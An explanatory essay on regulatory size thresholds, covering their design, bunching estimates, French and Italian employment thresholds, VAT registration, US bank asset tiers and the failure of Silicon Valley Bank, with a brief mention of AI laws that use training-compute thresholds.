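# Size thresholds in financial, platform and environmental regulation, and what they teach about thresholds for AI

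## What is a size threshold, and why do regulators use one?

A size threshold is a number, such as a bank's assets, a platform's users or a factory's yearly tons of emissions, above which legal duties begin or become stricter. Lawmakers have long used them. The US National Banking Act of 1864 generally required a national bank to start with $100,000 in capital, but $200,000 if it opened in a city of more than 50,000 people. Size thresholds are common in modern financial law. *Over the Line* (Labonte and Perkins, 2021), a report for the US Congress, describes asset thresholds for banks from $48 million to $700 billion.

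Some AI laws now work the same way. The European Union's AI Act and a Californian law on the most advanced models base duties on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Training compute is a proxy for what the model can do and how much damage it could cause, which are much harder to observe.

### The parts of a threshold

A size threshold specifies a metric, a level, a measurement date, the unit being measured, a duty, and rules for entry and exit. For example, the US Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires lenders to report on their mortgage lending. A bank must report if its total assets exceeded a set level on December 31 of the previous year. That level was $48 million in 2021. The test applies to each bank individually and is repeated every year, so a bank that shrinks below the level by the end of one year does not have to report for the next.

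Each of these parts affects which firms the law covers. Measuring assets only at year-end, for example, gives firms a reason to cut them in late December and let them grow back in January. Economists call this window-dressing. Some bank rules make it more expensive by averaging assets over four quarters.

The choice of unit matters as much. Some bank thresholds apply to the bank and others to the holding company that owns it. A group with three banks of $4 billion each is below a $10 billion threshold if it applies to each bank, and above it if it applies to the group. Where a threshold applies only to the smaller unit, firms have an incentive to split one activity into parts that each fall below it.

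A law's exit rule can release a firm as soon as it drops below the threshold, or only after it has stayed below for some time. A waiting period means the regulator has fewer firms moving in and out to deal with, but it also makes crossing the threshold harder to undo, which gives a growing firm more reason to hesitate before crossing.

Finally, rule-makers must decide whether to index the threshold, which means adjusting it automatically for inflation, economic growth, population or another series. The mortgage law began in 1975 with a $10 million threshold, and Congress added an inflation adjustment in 1996. Many other thresholds are not indexed.

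### Why lawmakers accept a proxy

Lawmakers usually use size as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they care about, such as whether a bank's failure would spread or whether a factory's smoke makes people ill. *Does Size Matter?* (Bradford, 2004) gives an example. Suppose the law should exempt factories that discharge little pollution, but measuring discharges is expensive. If pollution closely tracks output, and output closely tracks sales, then an exemption based on sales will cover nearly the same factories at a fraction of the cost. Both relationships have to hold, though. A small factory with an old furnace can pollute heavily despite its low output, and a factory that sells an expensive product in small quantities can have high sales despite its low output.

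*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) gives the usual economic account of the choice between a number and a judgment. A rule fixes the content of the law before anyone acts, for example by placing a requirement on every bank with more than $10 billion in assets. A standard leaves courts or agencies to supply the content afterwards, for example by placing the requirement on any bank whose failure would endanger the financial system. Rules typically take more work to write, but standards take more work to use, because firms and officials have to interpret them in each new case. A legislature writes a rule only once, so a number looks best when thousands of firms face the same question every year. Kaplow also pointed out that people follow the law more closely when they can easily find out in advance how it applies to them.

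Asset size does well on these counts. Banks already report their assets to regulators, so checking takes almost no extra work, and a bank can tell when it is approaching a threshold. Officials have no discretion in applying the threshold, so they have little room to favor a friend. Labonte and Perkins add that a single number may offer fewer ways around it than a test with several complicated criteria.

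A fixed threshold protects against favoritism in how the number is applied, but not in how it is chosen. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research group critical of many such rules, argues in *Regulatory Tripwires* that a fixed line gives firms a clear target for lobbying. Its main example is the $10 billion line above which US law caps the fees that banks earn on debit-card payments. ICLE traces that line to a political compromise made to win votes, not to any finding about banks of that size. This is an advocate's reading, but it is hard to dispute that legislators can bargain over a number as easily as over anything else.

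### Sparing small firms the fixed costs

A law might use a number because it is cheap to administer, but the usual reason for exempting small firms is that compliance has a fixed cost, which a firm pays regardless of its size. Hiring one more accountant is a noticeable expense for a bank with 20 employees, but not for a bank with whole departments of accountants.

Bradford turned this into a formula. Let F be the fixed cost of complying, a the further cost per unit of size, and b the benefit to society per unit of size. Regulating a firm of size S costs F + aS and yields bS. Costs exceed benefits, and the firm should be exempt, whenever

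S < F / (b − a).

As an invented example, suppose compliance costs a firm $50,000 plus 2 cents per dollar of sales, and prevents harm worth 7 cents per dollar of sales. The cutoff is then $50,000 divided by the net benefit of 5 cents per dollar, or $1 million in sales. Exemptions also have costs, because the regulator must check which firms qualify and firms must find out whether they do. If those costs come to $10,000 per exempt firm, the cutoff falls to $800,000. If they exceed $50,000, no firm should be exempt.

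Many older studies found that small firms spend more on compliance in proportion to their size. Bradford cites an estimate by Crain and Hopkins that US firms with fewer than 20 employees spent $6,975 per employee on federal regulation in 2000, about 60 percent more than larger firms. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2024), however, found that the share of a firm's wage bill that goes to compliance work rose with size up to around 500 employees and then fell. At its peak, the share was about 47 percent higher than in the smallest firms and 18 percent higher than in the largest. The study calculated these shares by combining descriptions of what each occupation does with wage data from about 1.2 million establishments for 2002 to 2014. The average share was between 1.3 and 3.3 percent, depending on how broadly compliance work was defined.

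This hump is consistent with the argument from fixed costs. Trebbi and colleagues attribute the falling side to fixed costs, which large firms spread by giving the work to specialists, and the rising side to the lighter rules that small firms already enjoy. Small firms therefore look cheap to regulate partly because thresholds exempt them. Bradford had warned that comparing firms under the full rules with firms under diluted ones reveals little about what the full rules would cost a small firm. The newer figures also leave out most capital spending, outside lawyers and accountants, and all of the benefits of regulation, so they cannot show where a threshold should go.

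### Two kinds of error

A proxy such as size will sometimes impose duties on a large firm that is harmless or exempt a small firm that is dangerous. Lawyers call the law overinclusive in the first case and underinclusive in the second. Kaplow separated this problem from the choice between rules and standards. The errors come from the law's simplicity, and a rule written in advance can be as detailed as its drafters are willing to make it.

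Suppose a country has 200 warehouses, of which 40 store materials that could cause a serious fire. Inspecting every warehouse would be slow, so the law requires sprinklers and a safety plan in any warehouse with more than 10,000 square meters of floor space.

| | Dangerous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10,000 m² (duties apply) | 30 | 20 |
| At or below 10,000 m² (exempt) | 10 | 140 |

The law misses 10 dangerous warehouses and burdens 20 harmless ones. If the legislature lowers the threshold to 5,000 square meters, the law misses only 3 dangerous warehouses but burdens 53 harmless ones. If the legislature raises it to 20,000, the law burdens only 4 harmless warehouses but misses 24 dangerous ones.

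No line removes both errors, so the best place to draw it depends on how bad each error is. If missing a danger is ten times as bad as requiring a needless safety plan, the line at 5,000 is the best of the three. If the two errors are equally bad, the line at 20,000 is slightly better than the one at 10,000. Only a better metric, such as the tonnage of flammable material in the building, could reduce both errors at once, but measuring it would bring back some of the inspection costs that the floor-area rule was meant to avoid.

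Counts of this sort are rare, but banking has one. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures US bank deposits, identifies "community banks" for research purposes by their lending, deposits and geography as well as their assets. Labonte and Perkins compared its list for the end of 2020 with a threshold of $1.74 billion in assets. They found 284 banks above the threshold that were still community banks, one of them with almost $23 billion, and 52 banks below it that were not. Together these were under 7 percent of the more than 5,000 US banks. But only around 900 banks had more than $1 billion in assets, so the 284 made up roughly a third, and probably more, of all the banks above the threshold. A threshold can therefore classify most of an industry correctly and still misclassify many of the firms above it. The count is based on business models, so it doesn't directly measure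 risk.

### What happens at the line

Firms can see a threshold and respond to it, and how strongly they respond depends on how crossing it changes their costs. A notch is a jump in total cost at the threshold, so a firm just above it is worse off than one just below. *Buenas notches* (Slemrod 2013) contrasts this with a kink, where only the rate on the next unit changes. Its clearest example of a notch is an American tax credit for retirement saving. A married couple with an income of $30,000 could claim 50 percent of up to $2,000 in savings, but a couple with $30,001 could claim only 20 percent, so the extra dollar of income could cost them $600.

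Size thresholds usually create notches, or sudden jumps in a firm's obligations, because many duties apply either in full or not at all. A bank that would otherwise grow to $10.1 billion in assets may therefore stay at $9.9 billion and not make some useful loans.

Lawmakers can soften the jump by using several tiers. Bradford imagines a law on access for disabled people under which small buildings need only Braille signs, medium-sized ones also need flashing alarm lights, and large ones need elevators as well. Brock and Evans (1985), in *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*, offered an early economic model of such tiers. Tiers replace one large notch with several smaller ones, but they don't remove the problem, because each tier has its own fixed costs. Lawmakers can also add a second criterion. Labonte and Perkins suggest, as an illustration, that a bank above $10 billion could keep its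 exemption if it held plenty of capital and did little trading. The test would then match actual risk more closely, but regulators would have more to check.

Where a notch is large, researchers look for bunching, an unusual concentration of firms just below the threshold. They measure it as excess mass, which is the number of firms observed there minus the number expected without the threshold. If 40 firms are just below the threshold and 25 would be there without it, the excess mass is 15.

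Bunching alone does not show how those 15 firms responded to the threshold. They may have actually stayed or become smaller, which is a real response, or they may have recorded or timed their activity to look smaller with little change in the activity itself, which is a reporting response. The difference matters for policy because a real response reduces output and jobs, while a reporting response mainly reduces the law's coverage. Slemrod has proposed that taxpayers shift the timing of transactions most readily, change their accounting less readily, and alter their real behavior least readily. He grants that nobody has fully explained this pattern, but it is a reason not to treat every cluster of firms as evidence of lost growth.

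Staying small to avoid regulation can sometimes benefit society. Bradford's formula mostly takes each firm's size as given, but *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (Kaplow, 2017) lets firms choose their output. Suppose a regulated factory makes 100 units that each cause $1 of harm, and that without regulation each unit would cause $2. If the exemption covers factories making up to 40 units, a factory that shrinks to qualify causes $80 of harm instead of $100. The factory ignores this benefit to society, so too few factories shrink. If the exemption covers up to 60 units, shrinking to qualify raises the harm to $120, and too many factories shrink. Higher compliance costs don't necessarily justify a higher threshold either. A factory on the verge of shrinking would lose about as much profit from reduced sales as it would save on compliance, so whether shrinking benefits society depends on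 the change in harm.

### Automatic triggers and designation

With an automatic trigger, a firm that crosses the threshold owes the duties without any further decision. The alternative is designation, a regulator's formal decision that a named firm or service falls under the stricter duties. Many laws combine the two. Under a rebuttable presumption, crossing the threshold counts as proof of importance or risk unless the firm shows otherwise. *Problems with Rules* (Sunstein, 1995) defends the general approach of letting officials and citizens make rules less rigid, although each such adjustment brings back some of the expense and discretion that the threshold was meant to avoid.

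A presumption of this kind also corrects only one of the two errors. In the warehouse example, the owners of the 20 harmless large buildings could argue for an exemption. The owners of the 10 dangerous small ones would keep quiet, so the regulator would need a power to act below the threshold to reach them. Some laws grant such a power. For example, US bank regulators can stop a small bank from using a simplified capital rule if they consider the bank too risky.

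## How is avoidance measured, and do firms stay small to escape labor and tax rules?

The bunching method measures avoidance by comparing the number of firms just below a threshold with the number that would be there without it. Economists can't observe that second number, so they estimate it from firms too far from the threshold to have a reason to avoid it. They have applied the method to taxpayers, employers and banks.

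### From a cluster to a cost

Suppose a country places new duties on firms with 50 or more employees. A researcher first draws the size distribution by plotting the number of firms with 30 employees, with 31, and so on up to 100. The next step is to fit a smooth curve through these points, leaving out sizes 49 to 54, where the rule seems to have moved firms. Extending the curve across the gap gives the number of firms to expect without the rule. These are invented figures:

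| Employees | Firms observed | Firms expected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 205 | 205 | 0 |
| 49 | 800 | 200 | +600 |
| 50 | 35 | 195 | −160 |
| 51 | 50 | 190 | −140 |
| 52 | 65 | 185 | −120 |
| 53 | 80 | 180 | −100 |
| 54 | 95 | 175 | −80 |
| 55 | 170 | 170 | 0 |

There are 600 more firms than expected with 49 employees, and 600 fewer than expected with 50 to 54. Because the two numbers match, the extra firms probably came from just above the threshold.

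The last step uses the cluster to estimate what the duties cost. The firms that gave up the most growth stopped at 49 employees instead of growing to 54. Firms that would have grown to 55 did not find it worthwhile to stay small, so for a firm on the margin, the duties must cost about as much as giving up five employees' worth of growth. Suppose that a firm d employees short of its most profitable size earns €500 × d² less per year. The loss rises with the square because the last person hired adds barely more than their wage, while each further cut loses more profit. Being five employees short costs €12,500 a year, which is the estimated yearly cost of the duties.

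The answer depends on the curve and the profit formula, and researchers can't observe either directly. The table also shows 325 firms with 50 to 54 employees, which could have saved money by shrinking to 49. They may be slow to adjust or unaware of the rule. If many firms are like this, the rule can be costly even when few firms cluster just below the threshold.

### France's 50-employee rules

French firms take on several duties when they reach 50 employees. In the years that most studies cover, they had to set up a works council (an elected body of employees with its own budget), a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing scheme. Firms cluster just below this threshold. In their 2018 tax returns, 1,213 firms reported 49 employees and only 537 reported 50, according to *Comment se comportent les entreprises à l'approche des seuils d'effectif ?* (Mikayelyan, Moura and Zbalah, 2025),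 an evaluation for the French government's policy institute, France Stratégie.

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution*, used tax records for French firms from 1995 to 2007 and based their main estimates on about 200,000 manufacturers. In their model, more talented managers run larger firms, and without the duties that begin at 50 employees, the number of firms would fall with size along a power law, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The duties can make firms pile up just below 50, leave few firms just above it, and shift the rest of the line down. The downward shift occurs only if their cost rises with each additional worker, because then even a firm of 2,000 people hires fewer than it otherwise would. A fixed cost would produce only the pile and the gap.

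The size of the shift therefore reveals the cost per worker. If the duties multiply labor costs by τ, the number of firms at each size beyond the gap falls to a fraction T of what the original line predicts:

T = τ^(−(β − 1)/(1 − θ))

Here β is the steepness of the line, and θ measures how quickly output grows as a firm adds workers. Garicano and colleagues took θ = 0.8 from earlier research and concluded that the duties act like a 2.3 percent tax on labor. If β were 1.8, for example, the exponent would be −4, and a 2.3 percent tax would leave about 9 percent fewer firms at each size. With θ = 0.5, which some other economists use, the same 9 percent shortfall would imply a tax of nearly 6 percent. Garicano and colleagues tried several ways of estimating θ and reported that plausible values did not overturn their results.

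The model then converts the tax into lost output. Firms above the threshold hire less, which lowers wages, so small firms gain from cheaper labor while workers and large firms lose. If wages could fall freely, the loss would be 1.3 percent of GDP. But France has a high minimum wage and strong unions, so in the main estimate wages fall only part of the way and some people become unemployed, which raises the loss to 3.4 percent. In an earlier version, Garicano and colleagues put the loss below 1 percent with flexible wages and above 5 percent with rigid ones.

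Gourio and Roys (2014) studied the same threshold in *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation* and reached a much smaller figure. In their model, a firm pays a sunk cost the first time it reaches 50 employees and a payroll tax in every period above the threshold. In their simulations, the jump in the real size distribution was best reproduced by a sunk cost of about one year's salary for an average employee and a payroll tax of only 0.04 percent. Removing the rules would raise output per worker by slightly less than 0.3 percent, or by roughly a tenth of that if the number of new firms responds to profits.

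### Do the firms at 49 really have 49 employees?

Both models start from the headcounts that employers report in their tax returns. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, rebuilt each firm's headcount from social security records for 2002 to 2015. Employers file these records for every worker because pensions and other benefits depend on them, which makes the records hard to manipulate. The spike at 49 employees disappears in the rebuilt figures. In *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (2022), the same researchers and Flavien Moreau concluded that a significant proportion of firms deliberately understate their workforce.

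The two sources often disagree by a worker or two even far from the threshold, so the pattern of mismatches is better evidence than any single mismatch. The share of firms that declare too few workers rises from about 50 percent to about 70 percent as true size approaches 50. Under-reporting by exactly one worker jumps at a true size of 50, under-reporting by exactly two jumps at 51, and the steps continue beyond 70. Each jump occurs at the size where under-reporting by that amount gives a declared number of 49. Askenazy and colleagues also considered whether noise in the payroll figures had blurred a real spike. Noise would move some firms from 49 to 50 and others from 49 to 48, so there should also be over-reporting below the threshold, but they found no matching pattern.

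Employers have little reason to fear getting caught. The tax office generally doesn't use the headcount to calculate tax, and doesn't check it. The legal count for a works council is more complicated, because it weights part-time and temporary staff by their hours. Unions and employees usually lack the data to calculate it, so they rely on the public figure the firm declared. Askenazy and colleagues describe a dispute over whether a firm owed its workers a profit-sharing payment for 2005. Two auditors disagreed about whether it had 50.31 or 49.98 employees in one of the decisive months, and France's highest civil court didn't settle the matter until 2017.

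As a result, the size a firm declares is effectively what triggers the rules. Among firms with a single site, the share with a works council rises from about 25 to 60 percent when declared size reaches 50, but does not jump when true size reaches 50. More than half of the firms with around 70 full-time equivalent employees had filed no report of a works council election. Much of the French cluster therefore comes from firms underreporting their size. Employees lose a council or a share of profits, but underreporting does not by itself mean that the firm declined to hire anyone. Firms declaring 49 employees added about as many workers over the following year as firms declaring 50 or more.

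This evidence makes the spike a weaker sign of lost growth, but it doesn't fully rule out the larger estimate. Garicano and colleagues had also got similar results with payroll data, because their estimated tax depends mainly on the downward shift, not the spike. They also showed that enough measurement error can make a real effect almost impossible to see. Askenazy and colleagues reply that their reconstruction, which includes many short jobs missing from the official full-time equivalent figures, shows no detectable drop at 50 either. The remaining dispute is about a possible small shift across hundreds of firm sizes, which is far harder to verify than a spike.

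### Why a visible cluster can mean a small loss

Even if every firm reporting 49 employees really had 49, the loss might be modest. In the invented example, the 600 firms that stopped at 49 gave up 1,600 jobs. By the same profit formula, they lost €2.7 million a year in profit, an average of €4,500 each. A firm that would have had 50 employees lost only €500. Firms close to the threshold are the most likely to shrink and lose the least by doing so. Some of the 1,600 people would find work at other firms, which would further reduce the loss to the economy.

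Now suppose that 10,000 firms have 55 or more employees and each bears the full €12,500. The total is €125 million, almost 50 times the loss at the firms that stayed small. Researchers can learn very little from the cluster about whether this larger sum reduces output, so they have to estimate the effect with a model.

The estimates of 3.4 percent and 0.3 percent differ mainly because the two models treat the cost of the duties differently. In the model of Garicano and colleagues, the duties raise the cost of every worker at every firm above the threshold, every year, so the most productive firms are permanently too small. In the model of Gourio and Roys, a firm pays most of the cost once, and afterwards the duties barely affect its hiring. The assumption about wages matters nearly as much and accounts for well over half of the larger estimate.

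Economists also disagree about what to count as a loss. Askenazy and colleagues found that firms declaring 40 to 49 employees earned about €6,400 in profit per employee, against €5,300 for those above the threshold. For a firm of 50, the difference is around €55,000 a year, of which they attributed about €40,000 to works councils and profit-sharing payments. Profit-sharing payments move money from owners to employees and need not reduce output. Value added per worker did not jump at the threshold. Firms choose what size to declare, so the comparison is not a clean experiment, but it suggests owners have good reason to avoid a rule even when it does little harm to production.

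### Five years' grace under the PACTE law

French legislators were concerned enough about firms' fear of crossing size thresholds to change the rules for crossing them. Under the older rules, a firm had to organize a works council election once it had reached 50 employees in 12 months out of the previous three years. Under the PACTE law of May 2019, in force since January 2020, a firm counts as having crossed a threshold only after five consecutive calendar years at or above it. If the firm then spends one full calendar year below the threshold, the duties lapse and the count starts again. The law also grouped most thresholds at 11, 50 and 250 employees and made counting methods more uniform, but it kept the older labor-law count for works councils and union delegates.

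The delay protects a firm that hires for one large order and then shrinks again, and it gives a growing firm time to prepare. But the reset creates a new way to avoid the duties, because a firm with 55 employees could drop to 49 every fifth year and never owe them. An amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, would have cut the period to three years. Its sponsors warned of avoidance strategies spread over several years.

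Mikayelyan and colleagues looked for effects of the law in data up to 2022. For every 100 firms that reported 48 or 49 employees in their tax returns, 39 reported 50 or 51 in 2016 and 52 did in 2022. The law may not explain the whole increase, because the figure had already reached 45 in 2019, before the new rules applied. Since 2018 the social security agencies have also sent firms an official headcount, which may have led some to declare more accurate numbers.

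Payroll data showed no cluster of firms just below 50 employees, either before or after the reform. The researchers then fitted a straight line to the logarithms of firm size and number of firms, using sizes from 12 to 150 but leaving out 30 to 70. On average, there were about 4,370 more firms with 30 to 49 employees than the line predicted. This excess was 4,828 in 2015 and 4,792 in 2022, so the reform made no visible difference. If all the excess firms had crossed the 50-employee threshold, France would have had 13 percent more firms with at least 50 employees in 2022.

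Firms with just under 50 employees were also slower to grow than those with just under 60. Of firms with 46 to 49 employees in 2016, 41 percent had reached 50 three years later, while 46 percent of those with 56 to 59 had reached 60. From 2019 to 2022, the shares were 47 and 51 percent. Firms of all sizes were growing faster by then, most likely because the job market was strong.

The excess of 4,370 firms is weaker evidence of avoidance than a spike at 49 employees would be. It is measured against a straight line, which firm sizes might not follow exactly even without the threshold. It also begins 20 employees below the threshold, where few owners can have been thinking about the duties that apply at 50. Mikayelyan and colleagues accept that other economic or institutional factors could have caused the excess. They found no sign that firms near 50 were creating subsidiaries, replacing workers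 with machines or relying on trainees, but they lacked the data to examine subcontracting.

It is also too early to call the five-year rule a failure. A firm that first reached 50 employees in 2020 completed its fifth year only at the end of 2024. Data ending in 2022 can show whether the promise of a delay encouraged firms to grow, but not what they do when the delay is about to end.

### Italy's 15-employee dismissal rule

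Italy long gave workers much stronger protection against dismissal in firms with more than 15 employees. In *Identifying the effects of firing restrictions through size-contingent differences in regulation*, Schivardi and Torrini (2008) used records from 1986 to 1998 that link workers to their employers. They followed firms over time, rather than measuring how many clustered near the threshold at one moment, and found that firms close to the threshold were about 2 percentage points less likely to grow.

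Schivardi and Torrini estimated the rule's long-run effect on firm sizes with a transition matrix, a table of the probabilities that a firm of one size will have any given size a year later. Applying the table repeatedly shows where the distribution of firm sizes settles. The effect was modest. A firm that puts off growing one year can still grow the next, so a small delay at the threshold need not keep many firms small permanently.

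A 1990 reform helps test whether the dismissal rule discouraged firms from growing. It raised dismissal costs for firms with 15 or fewer employees and left them unchanged for larger ones, so crossing the threshold increased those costs by less than before. Leonardi and Pica found that firms at the threshold became more likely to grow after the reform. This supports the view that firms had been holding back and that the difference in dismissal costs was at least part of the reason.

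### VAT registration and the cost of paperwork

Small businesses face a similar choice over value-added tax (VAT). A registered business charges VAT on its sales, reclaims the VAT it paid on its purchases and sends the difference to the government. Many countries exempt businesses whose yearly sales fall below a threshold.

Liu, Lockwood and colleagues, in *VAT notches, voluntary registration, and bunching*, studied British tax records from 2004 to 2014. They found clear bunching below the registration threshold, but also that almost half of the firms below it had registered voluntarily. What a firm buys and who it sells to help explain both findings. Registration forces a hairdresser to raise prices or accept a lower profit, because hairdressers have few purchases on which to reclaim VAT and their customers, as members of the public, can't reclaim what the salon charges. A workshop that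 makes parts for manufacturers can gain from registering, because it can reclaim the VAT on its materials and its customers can reclaim the VAT on the parts. The study found that firms with high input costs, few sales to the public and little competition were more likely to register voluntarily, while firms with the opposite traits were more likely to bunch.

The same threshold is therefore costly for some firms but no obstacle for others. A cost estimate based on the firms that bunch applies only to them and would be far too high for the rest. Some British firms may also have bunched by under-reporting their sales rather than limiting them. *VAT notches, voluntary registration and bunching* (Liu and Lockwood, 2016), an earlier version of the study, found suggestive evidence of such under-reporting.

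Firms that cluster just below a VAT threshold may be avoiding the tax or the paperwork that comes with it, and the cluster alone does not show which. Harju, Matikka and Rauhanen (2019), in *Compliance costs vs. tax incentives*, separated the two motives in Finland, where the threshold was only €8,500 in annual sales. Reforms had changed the VAT rate and the reporting requirements, so the researchers could see how firms responded to each. They found a large response to the threshold and attributed it to compliance costs, such as frequent filing and learning how the system works, rather than to the tax.

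The Finnish research institute VATT estimates in its summary *VAT turnover threshold keeps firms small* that compliance costs average about €1,600, nearly a fifth of the sales of a business at the threshold. The researchers found no evidence of tax evasion or of owners splitting their firms, and concluded that businesses actually sold less. In the French case, by contrast, many employers could grow and report fewer employees than they had. A government could also weaken the incentive to stay small by reducing compliance costs, without moving the threshold or cutting the tax. Harju suggested starting with the tax relief for small firms, which Finland could grant automatically instead of requiring an application.

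## Do banks shrink, or look smaller, to stay below regulatory thresholds?

Many French firms stay below 50 employees only in the figures they declare. Banks have less room to misstate their size, because they file detailed accounts with regulators every quarter. But they can hold back their growth, or cut some activities for a few days around the date when regulators measure them. The best evidence on growth comes from US thresholds based on total assets, and the best evidence on temporary cuts from an international rule that sets the largest banks' capital requirements mostly from data for a single day each year.

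### What begins at each US threshold

After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 put stricter duties on banks above $10 billion and $50 billion in total assets. A 2018 law raised the upper threshold to $250 billion, but let the Federal Reserve apply stricter standards to banks with at least $100 billion in certain circumstances. The Fed used that power in 2019, when it and two other regulators adopted "tailoring" rules that sort large banks into four categories.

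*Fear of $10 Billion* (Morgan and Yang, 2016) describes the duties under the 2010 act. *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks under the 2019 Tailoring Framework* (Siedlarek and Wang, 2026) describes the tiers that followed.

| Total assets | Main duties that begin there |
|---|---|
| $10 billion | Examinations by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau; a cap on debit-card fees; until the 2018 law, yearly stress tests run by the bank |
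| $50 billion (2010 act, since removed) | Stricter capital and liquidity rules; stress tests run by the Fed; yearly plans for winding up the bank if it fails |
| $100 billion (Category IV) | Stress tests run by the Fed every two years; liquidity rules |
| $250 billion (Category III) | Fed stress tests every year; tests run by the bank every two years; an additional limit on borrowing; tighter liquidity rules |
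| $700 billion (Category II) | Tests run by the bank every year; still stricter liquidity rules; capital must reflect changes in the market value of bonds the bank may sell |

A stress test estimates how much a bank would lose in a severe downturn. Liquidity rules require a bank to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a wave of withdrawals. Category I is for banks that regulators consider important to the global financial system, and it depends on a score rather than on assets.

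Measures other than total assets can also put a bank in the middle categories. A bank with $150 billion in assets moves up to Category III if it has at least $75 billion in short-term wholesale funding, which is money that other financial firms and investors lend it and can quickly withdraw. Large nonbank businesses or off-balance-sheet commitments have the same effect. For most banks, though, total assets decide the category.

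Of these duties, the debit-card cap has the cost that is easiest to estimate. It limits the fee to 21 cents plus 0.05 percent of the purchase, so a bank with more than $10 billion in assets earns at most 23.5 cents when a customer spends $50, about half the average fee before the cap. Morgan and Yang cite an estimate by Fed economists that the cap costs banks above the threshold a total of about $10 billion a year.

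### Fewer banks cross $10 billion

Morgan and Yang compared roughly five years before the Dodd-Frank Act with five years after it. They looked at banks with assets between $9 billion and $11 billion, counting each bank once per quarter. Before the act, 48 percent of these observations were below the $10 billion threshold, about what one would expect if the threshold did not matter. Afterwards, the share was 77 percent. They found no similar shift among banks with $7 billion to $9 billion or $11 billion to $13 billion in assets, so a general change in bank sizes is unlikely to have caused the clustering.

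They also followed banks with between $9 billion and $10 billion in assets. Before the act, the bank rose above $10 billion and stayed there for the next four quarters in 25 of 167 observations (15 percent). After the act, this happened in 16 of 217 (7 percent).

At least part of this clustering seems to come from real changes in what banks do, not just accounting adjustments. In *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018) found that banks just below the thresholds increased their assets and lending more slowly than other banks, and charged higher interest on business loans. A bank that only wanted to look smaller on paper would have no reason to charge higher interest.

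Some banks may instead wait until they can cross the threshold in one large step. Suppose crossing costs a bank $5 million a year, and it earns 1.6 percent on its assets, the average economists have used for US banks. Growing from $9.9 billion to $10.1 billion would add $3.2 million in yearly profit, less than the cost, while buying a bank with $3 billion in assets would add $48 million. A threshold meant to be lenient towards smaller banks can therefore encourage them to merge. Morgan and Yang mention many anecdotes of banks waiting for a big merger, but we can't tell from these how common the strategy is.

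They were also unsure whether avoidance is a problem. If very large banks endanger the financial system, a rule that discourages growth may do some good. This argument is much stronger at $250 billion than at $10 billion, because nobody considers a $10 billion bank systemically important. At the lower threshold, the public loses some lending and gets little extra stability.

### What avoidance suggests about the cost

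Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2022), in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, used the clusters of banks just below the thresholds to estimate what the Dodd-Frank duties cost banks. They treated the duties as a tax on profits that jumps at each threshold. They found no cost when they applied the same method to the years before the act, or to round numbers with no legal meaning.

The duties that begin at $10 billion in assets cost a bank as much as a 0.41 percent tax on its profits, and those that begin at $50 billion add another 0.11 percent. For a bank with $50 billion in assets and a 1.6 percent return, which earns $800 million a year, the combined cost is $4.16 million, enough to pay 52 compliance officers $80,000 each. Alvero and colleagues call the costs substantial, but they are far below the figures that banks reported in surveys, which the banks had reason to inflate when lobbying for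 lighter rules. The loss to companies that depend on bank loans was also modest, equivalent to a 0.02 percent tax on their output.

The debit-card cap suggests that this estimate is too low. For a bank with $10 billion in assets, a 0.41 percent tax on profits is about $660,000 a year, which is meant to cover every duty at the threshold. But the cap alone was estimated to cost banks $10 billion a year, at a time when all US banks together held less than $20 trillion in assets. If that loss were spread in proportion to assets, a $10 billion bank would lose at least $5 million a year. This is only a rough check, because banks differ in how much they earn from debit cards, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that many banks accepted costs they could have avoided by shrinking. Perhaps turning away customers is harder than Alvero and colleagues assume in their model. Slow adjustment is a less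 likely reason, since they got similar results when they left out the first years after the act.

### After the thresholds moved

The 2019 rules made it possible to test whether banks cluster below a threshold because of the regulation attached to it. Siedlarek and Wang studied US banks from 2016 to 2023. While the $50 billion threshold applied, about 75 percent of quarterly observations of banks with between $40 billion and $60 billion in assets were below it. After the threshold was removed, the cluster shrank, and banks crossed $50 billion about twice as often.

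New clusters of banks appeared below the new thresholds. Before the change, banks were spread fairly evenly between $80 billion and $120 billion, but afterwards many more were at around $90 billion. The cluster below $250 billion was smaller. This fits the design of the rules, because crossing $100 billion brings entirely new duties, while crossing $250 billion mostly tightens existing ones.

This is good evidence for the old threshold but weaker evidence for the new ones, because few US banks are near $100 billion. One bank that stayed at $90 billion from 2020 to 2023 would add 16 bank-quarters to the cluster. The new thresholds did not stop banks from growing past them. Five banks crossed $100 billion after the change, compared with four before it, and four crossed $250 billion, compared with two before. Siedlarek and Wang warn against reading much into these numbers, because pandemic relief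 payments increased bank deposits and inflation raised the dollar value of banks' assets.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a Californian lender to technology companies, was one of the banks that crossed $100 billion in those years. Its assets grew from about $71 billion at the end of 2019 to about $211 billion two years later. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. In March 2023, after SVB announced a loss on bond sales, customers withdrew $42 billion in one day, and regulators closed the bank the next morning.

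SVB passed $50 billion in assets in 2017, so the 2010 threshold would have brought it under the stricter standards well before it failed. Its chief executive, Greg Becker, had asked Congress in 2015 to raise that threshold. Under the 2019 rules, SVB entered Category IV only in mid-2021, once its average assets over four quarters exceeded $100 billion. Its first stress test by the Fed was not due until 2024. It was also exempt from the main international liquidity requirement, because the Fed applied it to Category IV banks only if they had a lot of short-term wholesale funding, and SVB relied on deposits.

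Some of this relief was the Fed's choice. The 2018 law let the Fed impose stricter standards on banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets, but the Fed chose lighter ones. The Fed's 2023 review of SVB's failure, led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision, put most of the blame on SVB's managers and on supervisors who were slow to act. But it also concluded that the tailoring rules and a less assertive style of supervision had made matters worse. It estimated that SVB would have fallen short of the liquidity requirement that applied before 2019.

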